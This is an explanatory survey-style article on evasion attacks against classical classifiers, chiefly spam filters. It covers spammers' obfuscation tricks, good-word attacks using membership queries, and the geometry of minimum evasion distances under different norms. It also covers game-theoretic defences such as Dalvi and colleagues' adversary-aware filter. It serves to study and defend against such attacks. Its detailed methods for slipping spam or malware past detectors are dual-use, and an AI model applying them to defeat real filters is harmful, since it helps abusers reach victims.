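# Evasion attacks against linear models, support vector machines, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour classifiers

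## What an evasion attack is, and the classifiers it was first studied on

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. The attacker alters the input, such as an email, a program file or a payment record, but not the classifier. A changed input that gets the wrong label is called an evading instance. The best-known evasion attacks today make deep networks misread images through changes too slight for a person to notice, and research on them took off in 2014. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, traces the field back to work on spam filters in 2004. Those filters used simpler models than deep networks, namely linear classifiers, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours.

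### The spam filter and its opponents

A statistical spam filter of the early 2000s learned from mail that someone had already sorted. It broke each message into tokens (words, pieces of web addresses, bits of HTML), counted how often each token appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, and combined the counts into a probability that a new message was spam. The programmer Paul Graham pointed out in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that a spammer could get past such a filter in only two ways: by adding more tokens typical of legitimate mail, or by using fewer typical of spam.

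In *The Spammer's Compendium*, John Graham-Cumming (2003) listed the spammers' tricks he had met while writing POPFile, a free mail filter. One sender put an invisible HTML comment in the middle of "millionaire", so that the reader saw the word but the filter processed two fragments. Others spaced out the letters of "mortgage", replaced its vowels with digits, printed innocent words in white on a white background, or hid a whole news report inside a bogus HTML tag. For nearly every trick, he described a fix that he had made or planned by hand. POPFile already stripped the comments and rejoined the word, merged the spaced letters, and skipped any tag that a browser would skip. He did not yet have a good fix for messages hidden inside a JavaScript program.

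At first the tricks worked rather badly. Graham reported a filtering rate above 99.7%, and found that misspellings tended to backfire because legitimate mail almost never contains them. His filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of .9848 and "V1agra" .9998. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, wrote that spammers had soon learned to fool the standard filters, and that the only remedy was "repeated, manual, ad hoc reconstruction of the classifier". The two accounts can be reconciled, because Graham was describing one filter, trained on his own mail and maintained by him, while Dalvi and colleagues were concerned with the labour of keeping such systems working. Zdziarski (2008), himself a filter writer, complained in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* that machine learning had become a "cat and mouse game", and proposed that filters should learn how to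 parse mail as well as how to score it.

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), separated attacks that garble the tokens from attacks that leave the tokens readable and shift the statistics. A better parser can undo a split word, but it can't counter the addition of fifty harmless words, because a filter that adds up evidence is supposed to count harmless words in a message's favour. Research on evasion grew mostly out of the second, statistical kind of attack.

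The earliest demonstrations date from 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes one that Graham-Cumming presented at the MIT Spam Conference that year. He padded a short spam with random words, and only 0.04% of the copies were delivered. When he added a remote image that reported back on delivery, 10,000 messages to a single user were enough to find a small set of words that got the spam through. Wittel and Wu added 100 common English words to each of 1,000 copies of one short spam. The filter SpamBayes passed 943 of them as legitimate, while another filter, CRM114, caught them all. Graham-Cumming notes the criticism that their test messages carried very little header information, which most filters of this type rely on heavily.

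### Evasion and poisoning

"Poisoning" in the title of that 2006 article covers two kinds of attack that researchers now distinguish. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) places evasion at the deployment stage, when the attacker modifies the inputs to an existing model. Poisoning belongs to the training stage, when the attacker controls some of the data, the labels or the model's parameters.

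In an experiment in the same article, Graham-Cumming set up a filter that retrained itself on every message it classified, then flooded it with junk messages whose bodies each held a single random eight-letter word. Each junk word diluted the filter's statistics and so lowered the spam probability of every real spam word. After 341,700 of these messages, the share of ordinary spam that the filter caught had fallen from 99.80% to under 97%. This attack let unaltered spam through by changing the filter, whereas in an evasion attack the filter is fixed and the spam changes. He judged the attack impractical, and a filter that does not train on its own decisions would defeat it.

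### Features, scores and errors

Before a classifier can process an email, software converts the email into a feature vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ), a list of numbers. In the simplest scheme, xᵢ is 1 if word i of a fixed vocabulary occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. In another, xᵢ is the number of times the word occurs. Both schemes discard word order. The set of possible vectors is the feature space, and the real emails, files and apps make up the problem space. A change that is easy to write down in feature space, such as setting x₁₇ to zero, may be hard to make to a real file that still has to run.

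The classifier applies a discriminant function g to the vector x and compares the result, a single real number g(x), with a threshold. By convention the malicious class is "positive" and the threshold is zero, so the label is "malicious" when g(x) ≥ 0 and "legitimate" when g(x) < 0. The points where the label switches form the decision boundary.

A false positive is a legitimate input labelled "malicious", and a false negative is a malicious input labelled "legitimate". Evasion attacks on detectors aim to cause false negatives. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003) explains that a missed spam is a slight irritation, while a lost letter may be a disaster. Designers therefore demanded strong evidence before they blocked a message. Fawcett cites one early filter that classified a message as spam only at a probability above .999. To minimise expected harm, a designer should block a message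 when the odds of spam exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative, so a threshold of .999 amounts to counting one lost letter as 999 times as bad as one missed spam.

That caution helps the attacker. A threshold of .999 is about 6.9 in natural log-odds, compared with 0 for an even-odds threshold, so a spammer needs fewer harmless words to get past the cautious filter.

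### The model families

**Naive Bayes** assumes that, within each class, the features are independent of one another. The evidence then becomes a sum:

g(x) = log [P(+) / P(−)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | +) / P(xᵢ | −)] − T

Here + stands for malicious and − for legitimate, the probabilities come from counts in the training data, and T is the logarithm of the cost ratio just described. Each word contributes its own log-odds regardless of the rest of the message. Graham's figures look starker on this scale: .9848 corresponds to about 4.2 and .9998 to about 8.5, so the disguise "V1agra" was roughly twice as incriminating as the word it was meant to hide. (He noted that the gap was unusually wide in his case, because so much of his legitimate mail was about spam.)

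When every feature is 0 or 1, the sum reduces to a weighted count of the words present, g(x) = w·x + b, where w lists one weight per feature and b is a constant. **Logistic regression** has the same form and converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x))). It fits the weights jointly to the training labels, so two words that always occur together split the weight that naive Bayes would give to each in full, counting the same evidence twice. Both are linear classifiers, so their decision boundary is a flat surface through feature space.

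A **support vector machine** (SVM) in its basic version is linear too. Among the flat boundaries that separate the training classes it picks the one with the widest margin, meaning the largest gap to the nearest training points, and it pays a penalty for any point on the wrong side. The more flexible version replaces the plain product of vectors with a kernel k(x, xᵢ), a measure of how similar two inputs are:

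g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

The sum runs over training examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ = +1 or −1. Training sets the weights αᵢ, most of which are usually zero, and the examples with positive weights are called support vectors. A common kernel is the radial basis function (RBF), k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, with a larger γ making it fall faster. The score is then a weighted vote of the support vectors, with those nearest x counting most, so the boundary can bend around clusters of data.

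A **decision tree** applies a chain of tests of the form "is feature j at most t?", each of which sends the input left or right, until it reaches a leaf that holds a score. A single tree tends to be unstable, so practitioners combine many of them into a **tree ensemble**, with g(x) = Σₜ fₜ(x), where fₜ(x) is the score of the leaf that x reaches in tree t. A random forest averages trees grown on random samples of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In both cases g is a step function, constant within box-shaped regions and jumping at their edges. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker cannot use the slope to decide how to change the input.

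A **k-nearest-neighbour** classifier stores the training set instead of fitting weights. To classify a new input, it finds the k closest stored examples and takes a majority vote of their labels. With labels of +1 and −1, g(x) is the average label of those k neighbours. Each of these families, or a close relative, had already been tried on spam. Fawcett's 2003 review cites Bayesian filters, SVMs, decision trees and memory-based methods, which include nearest neighbours.

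### Two versions of the attacker's problem

Let x⁰ be the input that the attacker would prefer to send, for instance the spam as originally written. One version of the problem asks for the cheapest change that alters the label:

minimise c(x⁰, x) over all x with g(x) < 0

The function c is the attacker's cost. Its smallest value among inputs that evade the classifier is the minimum evasion distance, or robustness radius, of x⁰. Dalvi and colleagues posed the problem this way, treating spam filtering as a game between classifier and attacker. In their version, the spammer gives up if the minimum cost exceeds the value of a delivered message, because an advert altered too much no longer sells anything.

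The other version fixes a budget and asks for the most confident error within it:

minimise g(x) over all x with d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used this form for their gradient-based attack on SVMs and neural networks. They chose it because an input that barely crosses the boundary is easy to catch again. Suppose a spam message scores 5 and each harmless word added lowers the score by 2. The smallest successful attack adds three words and ends at −1. If the filter's owner then moves the threshold from 0 to −2, the filter catches that message. An attacker allowed to add ten words would have ended at −15, and the message would still get through. This margin also matters to an attacker who has only an imperfect copy of the filter and does not know exactly where the boundary lies.

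Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that evasion attacks should change inputs as little as possible. They argue that small changes show how sensitive a model is, but that a security test should assume an attacker who uses the whole budget, and should plot accuracy against the size of that budget. They seem to be right about attackers but to undervalue the minimum distance slightly. If the distance can be computed exactly for every test input, the share of malicious inputs with a distance below d is the share that an attacker with budget d can get past the classifier, so the distances give the detection rate for every budget. The criticism applies more strongly to studies that report only an average distance, or that find the distance by a search that may have missed a smaller change.

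### Measuring the size of a change

Both problems require a measure of the change's size, usually an Lp norm. If a change raises one feature by 3, lowers another by 4 and leaves the rest alone, its L0 size is 2, the number of features changed. Its L1 size is 7, the sum of the absolute changes. Its L2 size is 5, the straight-line distance, and its L-infinity size is 4, the largest absolute change.

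The attacker's best strategy depends on the norm used to limit the changes. Under an L0 limit, the attacker picks a few features and changes them as much as the data allow. An L1 limit also favours changing a few influential features, but it restricts the total amount of change. An L2 limit penalises large single changes more heavily because it squares them, so the attacker spreads the changes over many features in proportion to their influence. An L-infinity limit applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can change every useful feature without reducing how much the others can change. Biggio and Roli report that, on images, L2 and L-infinity attacks adjust all the pixels slightly, while L1 attacks strongly alter a few scattered pixels.

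For spam, the L1 norm is a natural starting point. It is often weighted, as in c(x⁰, x) = Σᵢ cᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ⁰|, because some words are harder for the spammer to give up than others. With 0/1 features and all weights equal to 1, it counts the words added or removed, which makes it equal to L0. L-infinity is nearly useless on such data, because any limit below 1 forbids every change and a limit of 1 lets the attacker rewrite the entire message.

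### What the attacker may know

In the worst case for the defender, the attacker has the full model, including its features and trained weights, and can compute g(x) directly. Researchers call this perfect knowledge or a white-box attack. A weaker attacker can only submit inputs and see the labels returned, and each submission is called a membership query. An attacker may also have only similar data, such as spam and legitimate mail from another source, and use it to train a surrogate classifier, attack that, and hope the result carries over to the real target. An attacker with both data and query access can have the target label the surrogate's training set. Biggio and Roli call attacks that rely on queries alone "zero knowledge", but add that even there the attacker has some idea of the classifier's task and features. Someone who attacks a malware detector, for example, must at least know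 what kind of evidence it uses, because if the detector analyses how a program behaves when it runs, adding code that never runs will not change the score.

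## Why linear classifiers are easy to evade

In a linear classifier, where g(x) = w·x + b, raising feature i by one unit always adds wᵢ to the score. An attacker who knows the weights therefore knows the best direction in which to change an input, which is the same for every input. If adding a list of harmless words lowers the score of one spam message by 3, it does the same for any other message, unless that message already contains some of the words.

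### The distance to the boundary

Let δ be the change, so that the attacker sends x + δ and the new score is g(x) + w·δ. To bring a positive score down to zero, w·δ must equal −g(x). The size of δ this takes depends on how far a change of a given size can move the score. The dual norm of w is the largest movement that a change of size 1 can cause:

‖w‖\* = max { w·δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 }

A change of size r can thus lower the score by at most r‖w‖\*, and at least one change of that size lowers it by exactly that much. The minimum evasion distance is therefore

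r(x) = |g(x)| / ‖w‖\*

The attacker must go slightly further, because a score of exactly zero still counts as malicious. Multiplying w and b by ten does not change the distance, because the score and the norm of w both grow tenfold.

The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the distance formula for every p from 1 to infinity. The geometry is older than research on evasion. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) used a closed form for the nearest point on a plane, in any norm, to fit separating planes to data.

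The smallest change that evades the classifier also has a closed form. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) shows that the attacker changes feature i by an amount proportional to |wᵢ|^(q−1), in whichever direction lowers the score. This formula explains the strategies described earlier. An L2 attacker, for whom q is 2, changes features in proportion to their weights, while an L-infinity attacker, for whom q is 1, changes every useful feature by the same amount. As p falls towards 1, q grows without limit and the change to the most influential feature becomes far larger than the others, so an L1 attacker changes only that feature.

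At the point (1, 0, 1), the linear score g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1 equals 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5.

| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of w | Minimum distance | Cheapest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 (largest weight) | 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 | x₁ falls by 0.75 |
| L2 | √5.25 ≈ 2.29 | 1.5 / 2.29 ≈ 0.65 | x₁ falls by 0.57, x₂ rises by 0.29, x₃ falls by 0.14 |
| L-infinity | 3.5 (sum of weights) | 1.5 / 3.5 ≈ 0.43 | x₁ and x₃ fall by 0.43, x₂ rises by 0.43 |

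The formula assumes that features can take any value. If these three features were words that a message either contains or lacks, the attacker could not remove three quarters of the first word. Removing it entirely costs 1 and lowers the score to −0.5. When all words cost the same, the attacker starts with the word that lowers the score most and works down the list. When costs differ, finding the lowest-cost set of words that evades the classifier is a knapsack problem.

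### When more features help the attacker

Suppose the attacker can change each feature by up to a small amount e. Lowering the features with positive weights by e and raising those with negative weights by e lowers the score by e(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which is e times the L1 norm of the weight vector w. If the weights have an average absolute value of m, the score falls by emn, which grows with the number of features n even though no feature changes by more than e.

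Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, concluded from this sum that an attacker can evade a linear model with enough features through changes too small to notice. They tested a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images with 784 pixels each. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range between black and white.

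Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that the original score w·x also grows in proportion to n if the typical weights and pixel values stay the same. The attacker then has to change the score by more, and the ratio between the change an attacker can make and the original score stays the same. They enlarged the same digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, about 51 times as many features, and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Making 99% of the digits fail took a change of L2 size 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. They also pointed out that a person can easily see these changes, and that the weights look like the average 3 minus the average 7.

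A simple model shows how the number of features affects accuracy and evasion. Suppose each of n features averages +μ in malicious inputs and −μ in legitimate ones, with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives every feature a weight of 1. A typical malicious input then scores nμ. Noise shifts that score by only about σ√n, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who can change each feature by e can shift the score by en, because the changes all push it in the same direction. The attack succeeds once e reaches μ, however many features there are. Adding features as informative as the existing ones therefore makes the classifier more accurate but leaves this attack as hard as before.

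Suppose that accuracy stays fixed as the number of features grows, so that each feature carries less information. With σ = 1, about 98% accuracy requires μ = 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 features and 0.02 for 10,000. With 10,000 features, the attacker can flip a typical input by moving each feature a fiftieth of its standard deviation. Higher dimension therefore helps the attacker when a classifier gets its accuracy by combining many weakly informative features. Enlarging an image of a digit does not have this effect, because each new pixel is about as informative as the pixels around it.

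*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) analyses weak clues of this kind in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a label. Each of the m features equals the target divided by √m, plus noise. The best predictor gives each feature a weight of 1/√m, and its ordinary squared error is 1/m, which approaches zero as m grows. The L2 norm of the weights stays at 1, so an L2 attack of fixed size does roughly constant damage. Their L1 norm is √m, so the squared error under an L-infinity attack of fixed size grows without limit. However, the features themselves shrink as 1/√m, so a fixed change eventually becomes much larger than the values it alters. If the attacker's limit shrank at the same rate, the damage would level off.

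A linear classifier can classify noisy inputs well and still be easy to evade, because random noise is far less effective than a chosen change of the same length. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that, for a linear classifier with d features, random noise must be longer than the minimum L2 evasion distance by a factor of order √d to have a given small probability of changing the label. With 2,500 features and a 1% chance of a changed label, they found that the noise had to be at least 15 times as long. The noise must be longer because only about 1/√d of its length points across the boundary.

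The same paper shows that when the two classes are equally common and a linear classifier makes no errors, its average L2 evasion distance cannot exceed half the distance between the class averages. In the paper's example, one class of images shows a vertical line and the other a horizontal line, and the vertical-line images are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but only by brightness, so dimming a vertical-line image a little changes its label. With four pixels, a quadratic classifier can use the line's orientation instead, and the smallest evading change has length 0.71 however small the difference in brightness.

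Crossing the boundary counts as evasion only if the input's true label also stays the same. Tanay and Griffin built 100×100 images whose left half was noise and whose right half was all black or all white. The linear SVM did not use the left half, so to reach its boundary an attacker had to turn the whole right half grey, which would leave a person unable to tell the class too. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the exact condition for L2 changes. The true label stays the same if the input's distance from the true boundary exceeds the length of the change multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the learned ones. As that angle grows, an attacker can make larger changes without altering the true label.

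### Sparse weights and even weights

Two classifiers can be equally hard to evade in L2 but differ widely in other norms. Suppose one classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single feature out of 100 and ignores the rest, while another puts 0.1 on all 100. The L2 norm of the weights is 1 in both cases, so an input with a score of 1 is at L2 distance 1 from either boundary. An L1 attacker needs a total change of 1 against the sparse classifier and 10 against the even one, because changing a feature by one unit moves the even classifier's score by only 0.1. If no feature can change by more than one unit, an L0 attacker must change one feature to evade the sparse classifier and ten to evade the even one. The even classifier is easier to evade in L-infinity, where changing every feature by 0.1 is enough, while the sparse classifier still requires a change of 1.

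Franceschi and colleagues found that the gap between random noise and chosen changes, measured in L-infinity, scales with the ratio of the weights' L1 norm to their L2 norm. That ratio is 10 for the evenly weighted classifier and 1 for the sparse one. Against the sparse classifier, an attacker has almost no advantage over random noise because only one feature matters.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, were among the first to recommend even weights for security. According to Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, that advice rested on heuristics, and nobody had worked out when it would be right. Their answer is that it suits attackers who pay for each feature they change. They measured evenness as

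E = ‖w‖₁ / (n‖w‖∞)

which is 1 when all weights are equally large and 1/n when only one is non-zero. Designers often want sparse weights for other reasons, because a model that reads few features needs less memory and computing time and is easier to interpret.

Demontis and colleagues compared five linear SVMs that differed in how training penalised the weights. One was trained to keep its largest weight small, which makes the weights more even. They tested the SVMs on detecting spam from the presence or absence of 200 words, and on detecting malware in PDF files from counts of 114 keywords. On both tasks, the SVM with more even weights lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. In a demonstration on a handwritten 9 disguised as an 8, it resisted an L1 attack better than the standard SVM did, but an L2 attack less well. Demontis and colleagues did not run L-infinity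 attacks, so the claim that sparse weights help against those attacks is based on the formula.

On the PDF files, the evenness of a classifier's weights was an imperfect guide to how hard it was to evade. One SVM had less even weights than the standard SVM but was harder to evade. Demontis and colleagues explain that E counts every weight, while their attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file. An attacker who can only add keywords can exploit negative weights but not large positive ones.

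A similar correction applies when some features are harder to change than others. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives each feature i a cost cᵢ per unit of change. An attacker then moves the classifier's score furthest per unit of cost by changing the feature with the largest |wᵢ|/cᵢ, where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The defender should therefore even out these ratios, and can safely put a heavy weight on a feature that the attacker cannot easily alter.

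### Good word attacks

The spam experiments in Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), put numbers on this weakness. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which for two classes and 0/1 features is logistic regression, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter had just under 290,000 features. With thresholds set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. (Some of that 10% reflected users' labelling mistakes. The filters were easier to evade at a 5% rate, which fits the earlier point that a cautious threshold helps the spammer.)

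To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. The more accurate filter had more extreme weights. Its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes.

In a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback and has to guess which words are good. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them, which fits the poor results of Graham-Cumming's random padding. Adding the most common English words did help, but getting half the blocked spam through took between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the words. Words much more common in ordinary text than in a public archive of spam worked best. With the best source of text, 112 such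 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. However, the source that worked best on one filter worked worst on the other, and a spammer without feedback would not know which to use.

An active attacker can also make membership queries by sending test messages. Lowd and Meek's method changes a legitimate message one word at a time towards a spam message until the label flips, which leaves a message just over the spam threshold. Adding a single candidate word to this message shows whether the word is good, because even a modest negative weight flips the label back. A longer version of the search looks for the strongest good words. It first adds a spam word to the borderline message, so that only good words with a larger weight can flip the label back.

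| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, best list | 112 | 149 |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

The maximum entropy filter was slightly harder to evade than naive Bayes when the attacker had no feedback. Once the attacker could find its extreme weights, it became much easier to evade, as the L1 formula predicts for uneven weights. Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, and each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. The number of queries is practical for a spammer trying to reach ten million mailboxes behind one filter, but probably not for one trying to reach a thousand.

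The only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. They let a simulated spammer add up to 100 words per message from a list of 1,000 strong good words, and the amount of spam blocked fell by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for maximum entropy. After they retrained the filters on the altered messages, both blocked about as much as before the attack. But the simulated spammer kept using the same list after the retraining. A real one could search for new words, and Lowd and Meek wrote that they could only "assume (and hope!)" that the filter's owner would be faster.

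## Spam filtering as a game between classifier and attacker

Retraining repairs a filter only after spammers have changed their messages. Dalvi and colleagues, writing a year before Lowd and Meek, tried to anticipate these changes. They worked out the best attack against a given filter, then built a second filter that accounts for it.

### What each side wants

In their game, an attacker picks a rule A for changing messages and a defender picks a classifier C. Each side wants the highest average payoff:

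attacker: Σ P(x, y) · [u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

defender: Σ P(x, y) · [u_D(C(A(x)), y) − V(x)]

The sums run over every possible message x and its true class y, weighted by how often each pair occurs. A(x) is the message after the attacker's changes, and C(A(x)) is the label the classifier gives it. The payoffs u_A and u_D depend on that label and on the true class. W is the cost of the changes, and V is the cost of measuring the features, which is close to zero for words in an email. The attacker cannot alter legitimate mail, so A(x) = x for those messages.

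In the experiments, each delivered spam message was worth 20 to the attacker, and every other outcome was worth 0. The defender gained 1 for each correct label, lost 1 for each missed spam message, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each blocked legitimate message. With a penalty of 10, the defender does best by blocking a message when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5.

One way to solve such a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every change to a message either lowers the attacker's utility by one unit or is impossible. But computing it requires the exact probability of every possible message, and in general there are far too many strategies to search. With five yes/no features, there are 32 possible messages and more than four billion ways to label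 them.

They therefore studied a short sequence of moves. The defender trains naive Bayes on mail the attacker has not modified, the attacker responds optimally to that filter, and the defender responds optimally to that attack. Both sides know all the payoffs and costs, and the attacker also knows the trained filter.

### The attacker's cheapest disguise

Under naive Bayes, each change lowers the score g(x) by a fixed amount, its gain. Let dᵢⱼ be 1 if the attacker changes feature i to value j and 0 otherwise, with gain Gᵢⱼ and cost Wᵢⱼ. The attacker's problem is then an integer linear program:

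minimise Σ Wᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

subject to Σ Gᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ ≥ g(x), with at most one new value for each feature

Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage of x. The attacker uses it only if it costs less than a delivered message is worth. A score of exactly zero counts as legitimate in their formulation, so the gains only have to add up to the original score.

Suppose a spam message scores 3, and the spammer can add any of three words:

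| Added word | Gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "conference" | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| "meeting" | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| "notes" | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

A spammer who picks the word with the highest gain per unit of cost starts with "conference". That leaves the score at 0.5, so the spammer must add a second word, bringing the total cost to 3 or 3.5. The lowest-cost disguise uses "meeting" and "notes", which together lower the score by exactly 3 at a total cost of 2.5.

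Choosing which words to leave out is a knapsack problem, in which a bag of limited capacity must be filled with the most valuable items. Together, the three words lower the score by 5.5, which is 2.5 more than necessary. The spammer can therefore leave out words with a total gain of up to 2.5, and wants to save as much money as possible. Here, leaving out "conference" uses the full 2.5 and saves 2. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

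Dalvi and colleagues made it manageable by rounding the gains to whole steps and using dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller versions of the problem. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by w steps using only the first i features. When each feature has one possible change, with gain Gᵢ and cost Wᵢ,

F(i, w) = min { F(i−1, w), F(i−1, w − Gᵢ) + Wᵢ }

The first option leaves feature i alone and the second changes it. With steps of 0.1 and the words in the order of the table, the spammer needs to compute F(3, 30). Leaving out "notes" gives F(2, 30) = 3.5. Adding it gives F(2, 18) + 1 = 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, which is the smaller value. The program solves each smaller problem once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of steps and the number of available changes.

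The spammer can sometimes rule out evasion without searching for a set of words. If a delivered message is worth only 2 to this spammer, and the best rate is a reduction of 1.25 per unit of cost, then words with a total cost of at most 2 can lower the score by no more than 2.5. This is not enough, so the spammer gives up.

### The defender's reply

The attack alters only one quantity in the defender's calculation, namely how often spam takes a particular form. If x′ is the message that arrives, its new probability among spam is

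P_A(x′ | +) = Σ P(x | +), summed over every x with A(x) = x′

This adds up the probabilities of all the originals that the attacker would have turned into x′, including x′ itself if the attacker would have sent it unaltered. The defender uses this sum in place of P(x′ | +) and otherwise classifies as before.

Suppose a delivered message is worth 5 to the spammer in the example. A message arrives that contains "meeting" and "notes" and has a naive Bayes score of exactly 0. Four versions of the spam could have led to it: one with neither word, one with only "meeting", one with only "notes", and one that had both from the start. Naive Bayes counts only the last of these. The new filter also counts the other three, which pushes the odds of spam above the threshold, so it blocks the message. To save money, the spammer stopped right at the boundary, where any extra probability of spam changes the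 label.

Checking every possible original would take too long, but two facts narrow the search. Every change in a minimum-cost disguise is necessary, so undoing any one of them must turn the message back into detectable spam. And if x′ is the minimum-cost disguise for some original, it is also the one for every message partway between the two. The defender can therefore start with messages that differ from x′ in a single feature. In the experiments, summing over only those messages worked well.

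Dalvi and colleagues tested the filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The attacker could add up to 20 words, add words with up to 200 characters in total, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the filters missed this much of the spam:

| Attack | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
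|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words, equal cost | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, cost by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter almost completely undid the damage from added words, but was less successful against synonyms. It also blocked no legitimate messages in either word-adding test, while naive Bayes blocked two. Dalvi and colleagues explain that spammers rarely send spam unaltered, so a message that looks like plain spam is more likely to be legitimate.

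### When the attacker does something else

An attacker can exploit the same reasoning. If naive Bayes would block a spam message and the spammer could have disguised it, the formula assigns the unaltered message a probability of zero among spam, so the new filter lets it through. The word-adding attack got all 481 spam messages past naive Bayes, including the 387 that naive Bayes had caught before they were disguised. By the formula, the new filter would therefore pass all 387 if the spammer sent them unaltered.

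A spammer can also get through by adding more words than necessary. In the example, adding all three words costs 4.5 and lowers the score to −2.5. Removing any one of them would still leave the score at or below zero, so this message is not the cheapest disguise of any original message. The formula therefore adds nothing to its probability among spam, and the filter passes it. The spammer still makes a profit, because a delivered message is worth 5. Biggio and Roli recommended testing against this kind of attacker.

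A defender could assume that some spammers do nothing and others do too much, but would then have to estimate how common each kind is.

### Why the repeated game oscillates

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more rounds. In each round, the attacker trained a naive Bayes model on the labels from the defender's latest filter and worked out the best attack on that model, and the defender then responded to the attack. The adversary-aware filter did better than naive Bayes in every round, but when the attacker added words, the defender's payoff kept alternating between two values.

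This happens because good words go in and out of use. The spammer first adds the words most typical of legitimate mail. The next model is trained on the altered spam, where those words are common, so they no longer lower the score and the spammer switches to others. The first words then disappear from spam, which makes them good words again in the following model, and the spammer goes back to them.

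The game may still have an equilibrium despite this cycle. Each side replies only to the other's previous move, and two players who do that can keep cycling without ever reaching an equilibrium, even if one exists.

### Both sides move at once

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, looked for conditions under which a game of this kind has exactly one Nash equilibrium. In their game, the defender chooses the weights w of a linear classifier, and at the same moment the senders replace each training message xᵢ with a changed version ẋᵢ. In the logistic regression version, with all n messages counting equally, each side minimises a cost:

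defender: (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ w·ẋᵢ)) + (ρ_D / 2) ‖w‖²

senders: (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(w·ẋᵢ)) + (ρ_S / 2n) Σ ‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖²

All senders, including legitimate ones, want low scores, and ρ_S sets how heavily they are penalised for changing a message. The penalty ρ_D discourages the defender from using large weights. Legitimate senders have little reason to change anything because their mail already scores low. On mail from an email provider, the average spam message gained 22.5 words and lost 31.2 at equilibrium, while the average legitimate message gained 0.7 and lost 1.0.

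The game has at least one equilibrium if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are strongly convex, and each side chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. Treating each word as either present or absent makes the set of possible emails non-convex. Allowing fractions of a word makes it convex, but also makes the filter somewhat overcautious. If there are several equilibria and each side prepares for a different one, both can do arbitrarily badly.

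To guarantee a single equilibrium, Brückner and colleagues also require the two losses to have the same curvature and the two penalties to be strong enough in combination. A further technical condition holds automatically when the penalty for changing one message does not depend on the others. For the logistic game, ρ_D ρ_S ≥ 1 is enough. The smaller the penalty for changing messages, the more strongly the defender has to limit the weights.

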